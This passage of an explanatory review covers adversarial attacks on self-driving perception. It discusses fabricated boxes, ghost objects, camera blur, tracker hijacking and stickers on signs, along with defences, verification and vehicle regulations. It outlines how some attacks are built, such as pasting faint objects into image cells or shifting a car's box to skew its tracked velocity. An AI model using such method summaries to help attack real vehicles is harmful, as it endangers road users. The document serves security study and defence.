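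To compute the perturbation, they started from the any-class loss and also tried a version that favours small boxes, which, as in *Daedalus*, are less likely to be discarded as duplicates. They also reduced the step size after every iteration. With constant steps, successive changes can partly cancel out, and the false boxes keep jumping around. Mean average precision does not reflect this movement, because it stays at zero wherever the false boxes are.

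Wu and colleagues tested the attack on 30 seconds of video from each of seven maps in the CARLA driving simulator. They computed one perturbation from the first map, using ε = 8, and applied it to all seven. When the perturbation had been trained for 100 iterations, the detector drew an average of 346 boxes per image on the first map and between 25 and 100 on the other six. With a perturbation computed by *TOG*'s method, it drew about three or fewer on every map.

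The drop from 346 to between 25 and 100 shows that the perturbation was partly fitted to the streets it was trained on. But even 25 false boxes in an unfamiliar town is a large effect for a fixed pattern, particularly as the recordings differed in weather and time of day.

The comparison with *TOG* is harder to interpret because *TOG* differed from the other method in its loss, its random starting point and its constant step size. In separate tests on single images, Wu and colleagues found that *TOG*'s loss beat the plain any-class loss once they let the step size shrink quickly. Much of the gap may therefore come from the step size, which an attacker using *TOG* could easily change.

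They also reported an image-specific version that ran at 12.44 frames a second, which they called real time because the recordings had 10 frames a second. It would be too slow to update the perturbation on every frame from a camera that records 24 frames a second.

A detector that reports 346 objects also poses a different threat from one that reports a single false stop sign. So many boxes would be easy to recognise as a fault, but they could still do harm by slowing the detector. Chen (2024) found in *Overload* that the time a detector spends removing duplicates depends mainly on how many candidates enter that step, and designed images to exploit this. False objects could therefore delay the report of a real pedestrian, even if the car's later software discarded every false one.

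## What tests on complete driving systems show

A false object or a wrong steering value is dangerous only if the rest of the vehicle acts on it. Wu and Ruan presented their steering attack as a warning, and Wu later called imperceptible perturbations a threat to autonomous vehicles. However, the measurements in Wu's two conference papers cover only the output of a single network.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, argued that studies such as Wu's driving paper often assume unrealistic access to the network's weights and do not test the best driving systems, which combine cameras with other sensors. They also noted that Wu's simulated roads had no traffic. They wrongly described the driving model, which NVIDIA designed, as Wu's own, but the rest of their criticism is fair.

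### Driving with ghost objects and blurred images

Sahu and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator on two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser. Transfuser combines camera images with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Interfuser also uses several kinds of sensor and has a safety controller that restricts its driving commands. The attacks altered only the camera images. The attacker could not see the systems' weights or query the systems.

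One attack adds ghost objects using the method in *Steal Now and Attack Later* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The attacker collects pictures of objects that detectors recognise easily, for example from public datasets. A program divides the target image into a grid and pastes these objects into cells where a detector finds little. It then weakens and recolours them until no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Chen and colleagues designed the method to slow detectors down, and it also worked against Google's commercial image-recognition service, at an average cost of under a dollar per attack.

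CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. The factor starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5 for each pedestrian hit, 0.6 for each vehicle hit and 0.7 for each red light run.

| Camera images | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100 | 74 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4, every frame | 23 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4, every fourth frame | 1.1 | 70 |
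| Ghost objects, ε = 8, every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8, every fourth frame | 22 | 35 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every eleventh frame | 36 | 70 |

With ghost objects at ε = 8 in every frame, Transfuser finished the route but had five collisions and ran a red light. Interfuser had one collision, and the penalty of 0.5 shows that it hit a pedestrian. Interfuser's score fell from 74 to 50, which understates the harm because without the attack it lost points only for driving so slowly that it ran out of time.

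The results are irregular. Transfuser did far worse when attacked at ε = 4 in every fourth frame than at ε = 8 in every frame, although Sahu and colleagues concluded that the attack gets stronger as ε rises. They used one route of 1,130 metres in heavy traffic, and the penalties match whole numbers of infractions, so each score probably comes from one run. A slight change in the car's driving also changes how the surrounding traffic moves. In a third attack, which simulated electromagnetic interference with the camera, Interfuser scored 100 in three of nine settings, higher than its score with no attack.

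The table therefore can't rank the settings, but the overall difference between attacked and unattacked runs is clearer. All twelve runs with ghost objects included a collision or a red-light violation, and neither of the two unattacked runs did. Sahu and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the ghost objects rather than from any disturbance to the image.

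The ghost objects barely moved the cars sideways. At ε = 8 in every frame, Transfuser's average distance from the lane centre rose from 0.23 to 0.26 metres, and Interfuser's from 0.14 to 0.19. The collisions therefore probably had more to do with braking and giving way than with steering, so this failure differs from the one in Wu's driving paper.

The blur, which simulates an attack that uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, did push the cars out of their lanes. With every frame blurred, Transfuser had eleven collisions and got stuck after 65% of the route, while Interfuser got stuck after 9%. A person looking at the images would notice this much blur.

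### How tracking removes brief false boxes

Transfuser and Interfuser do not depend on a separate object detector, so these tests don't show how a fabricated object would affect a modular driving system. In a modular system, a tracker first links the detector's boxes from successive frames into a path for each object, and the planner uses those paths to predict where the objects will go.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains how the tracker filters out errors. The tracker starts a track only after an object has been detected in several frames, and deletes the track only after the object has gone undetected for much longer. With settings taken from earlier work, these periods are 6 and 60 frames for a camera recording 30 frames a second.

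These settings make it easier to fabricate an object than to hide one. An attack that succeeded independently on 90% of frames would succeed on six in a row about 53% of the time, but on 60 in a row only about 0.2% of the time. Both figures are probably too low, because neighbouring frames look alike and real successes therefore tend to cluster. Wu's detection attack has the easier task of fabricating objects, but we can't tell how often its boxes would pass the filter without measuring how long they last.

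Jia and colleagues also exploited the tracker, which stores a position and velocity for each object, predicts its next box, and corrects the prediction when the detector supplies that box. Their attack erases a car's real box and adds a fake one slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the same car. The tracker then calculates a false sideways velocity. Once the attack stops, the predicted position may have drifted too far to match the real car.

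The false track can then last another 60 frames, in which time the attacked vehicle travels about 28 metres at 50 km/h. The real car has no track for 6 frames, or about 2.8 metres of travel at the same speed. A parked car could seem to pull out in front of the attacked vehicle, or a car ahead could seem to leave the lane.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 driving videos, chosen by hand from a random sample of 100, with YOLOv3 as the detector. Attacking three consecutive frames worked nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the car's box succeeded at most about 25% of the time. They altered recorded video and ran no planner, so the emergency stops and crashes they describe are predictions. The attack also needs a box of a certain size in a precise place, and Wu's losses include no target for size or position.

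Wu's thesis reported a significant fall in tracking accuracy. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Ruan did not co-author, gives figures for similar attacks. It combined YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with four trackers and tested them on seven CARLA maps. The image-specific attack used ε = 8 and updated the perturbation once per frame for 300 frames.

With YOLOv3, a score that combines finding objects with following them consistently fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With YOLOv4 it fell to 25–27%. Another score, multiple object tracking accuracy, is

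1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / real objects

and can fall below zero. It reached −773% in the worst case, which means almost nine errors for every real object. A tracker evidently cannot filter out false boxes that keep coming.

Even so, these scores overstate the danger to a vehicle, because they count a falsely detected bird as heavily as a falsely detected car. The false objects produced by a universal perturbation were mostly birds for YOLOv3 and chairs for YOLOv4. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that driving systems mainly track vehicles and often discard small boxes like these. They suggest that an attack aimed at particular classes would do more harm.

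Other evidence shows that detection errors may not affect the rest of a driving system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on a full system with tracking, planning and control.

But later stages can also pass an error on. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from 2021, Liang, Jiao and colleagues tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a simulator. They placed a patch, designed to look like dirt, on the road. As the car approached, the lane detector's confidence in the lane lines fell, so the planner gave more weight to its fallback, a predicted path. The patch had bent that path too, because it came from the same network, and the car moved more than a metre sideways, into the opposite lane.

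### Tests on commercial vehicles

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported the largest test on production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands and put printed stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs to hide the signs from the cars. They did not know the cars' networks, so they designed the stickers on two publicly available detectors, using three published methods.

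They tried 30 combinations of method, detector, car and sign, three times each. Two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar networks. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph, so they do not show how the stickers would perform at ordinary speeds or in poor light.

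Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory for signs may explain much of the difference. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if it was visible for only one second and then hidden for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, while one that fabricates a sign has to work only once.

Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability f. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are

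- Hiding a sign: fᵐ
- Fabricating a sign: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and fabrication about 97%. The real gap would be smaller if an attack tended to work either throughout the approach or not at all. Wang and colleagues calculated success rates of 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for fabrication with one published method, using outdoor measurements of printed signs and detectors the attacker had not seen.

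Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed twice had it. Differences between the cars' own networks and the detectors used to make the stickers probably also mattered.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported a more worrying result from an earlier test, in which printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions, also without knowledge of its network. Both studies used printed signs and did not alter the digital image after the camera had taken it, so they provide little evidence of how a production car would respond to Wu's perturbations. The memory result is still relevant because a stop sign fabricated only briefly might affect a car after the attack ends.

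### Protecting and checking the images

A manufacturer could block the attack on the camera's connection by having the camera add a cryptographic code to every frame. The car's computer would check the code and reject any frame that a device on the cable had changed. This would not stop a dishonest camera maker, who could alter the image before adding the code, or malicious software that altered it after the check. It also would not stop attacks that use printed signs or acoustic blur, which affect what the camera records.

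Cross-checking sensors covers more kinds of attack. Liang and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's results with lidar, GPS and earlier frames, especially when the network's confidence falls. But Transfuser collided five times even with intact lidar data, so giving a network a second sensor is not enough by itself. A separate check might work better. Lidar could help expose a fabricated car in an empty lane, but it would be less useful against a stop sign fabricated over a real pole, where an up-to-date map of known signs would help more.

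Sahu and colleagues propose a small network to detect attacks. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras and compares each frame with the previous one, then labels the newest images as normal or as one of the three attacks they studied. Each check takes 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics card. The network correctly labeled all 4,450 test examples from a route not used in training.

The test's size and choice of attacks limit what that result shows. The test included 1,780 normal examples, and zero false alarms in that many independent examples is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.17%, or one every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second. The test also used the same three attacks as the training. Methods that looked for unusual images without being trained on the attacks separated out the blur but not the ghost objects, so the network may need to be trained on an attack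 before it can recognise it.

Sahu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. They argue that it would be hard to shape sound or electromagnetic interference precisely enough to evade it. This is reasonable for those two attacks, but not for an attacker who can set each pixel value directly and could include the detector in the gradient calculation. The car also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. If it stops whenever it detects an attack, an attacker can stop it with a deliberately obvious attack.

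### What a proof could guarantee

Verification would not require anticipating particular attacks. For a given camera frame, it could prove that the steering value stays between, say, 0.05 and 0.12 under any perturbation up to size ε. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) presents a way to compute such a range. The method was tested on classifiers, but it also applies to a network with a single steering output.

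The method relies on a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Suppose only one pixel value x can vary, and the network gives the steering value w(y) when x = y. Then for every other x, the steering value is at least

w(y) − K|x − y|

On a graph, this is an upside-down V with its tip at the tested point. Several tested points produce a sawtooth line that the true curve cannot go below. The program tests the network at the sawtooth's lowest point, which raises the line there, and repeats until the line's lowest point is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest steering value found. The same procedure turned upside down gives the upper limit.

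With two pixel values, the program has to repeat its search over the second for every value it tries for the first. If each level needed ten trials, 8 pixel values would take 100 million evaluations of the network, and the 153,600 in Wu's driving images would take 10^153,600. Ruan and colleagues use a more efficient search, but they also proved the problem NP-complete, and no known algorithm for NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

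In their image tests, they let 8 pixels vary over their full range in 14-by-14-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. For one picture of a zero, no change to those pixels could lower the network's confidence in the right answer below 74.36%, within the tolerance. The amount of computation the search needs depends on the number of altered inputs and not on the size of the network, which was an advantage over earlier tools limited to hundreds or thousands of neurons. But the search suits attacks that change a few pixels a lot, and Wu's driving attack changes nearly all of them slightly.

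The guarantee also requires K to be large enough. To save time, Ruan and colleagues propose estimating K from the steepest slope found so far and adding a margin. They show that the search still converges in the long run, but if it stops while the estimate is too low, the computed range could be too narrow.

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents a later tool that also computes ranges with provable guarantees. Other verifiers carry ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer, so they can cover small changes to every pixel at once. Some can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, although their ranges are often wider than the true ones. NVIDIA's steering network is much smaller, so such tools could plausibly verify it, but a modular system with a detector, tracker and planner is much harder to verify.

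Even a perfect verifier would not make the driving network Wu attacked safe. The image-specific attack moves the network's steering by 0.478 on average at ε = 1, so the steering range the verifier proved would have to be at least that wide on a typical frame. The developer would first have to train a more robust network. Each proof also covers only one frame, and a camera recording 24 frames a second produces 86,400 in an hour.

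### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicles in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them, and monitor for attacks after the vehicles are sold. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use this approval system.

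The regulation's list of threats includes unauthorised hardware that enables a man-in-the-middle attack, replacement of sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The list clearly covers a device on the camera's connection. It covers a printed sign less clearly, because the attacker never touches the vehicle. The regulation does not set a value of ε that a network must withstand or a limit on how far its steering may move.

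In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it define safety requirements for an AI component and provide evidence that the component meets them. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or customer demands it, and the manufacturer decides how much robustness is enough, as under the UN regulation.
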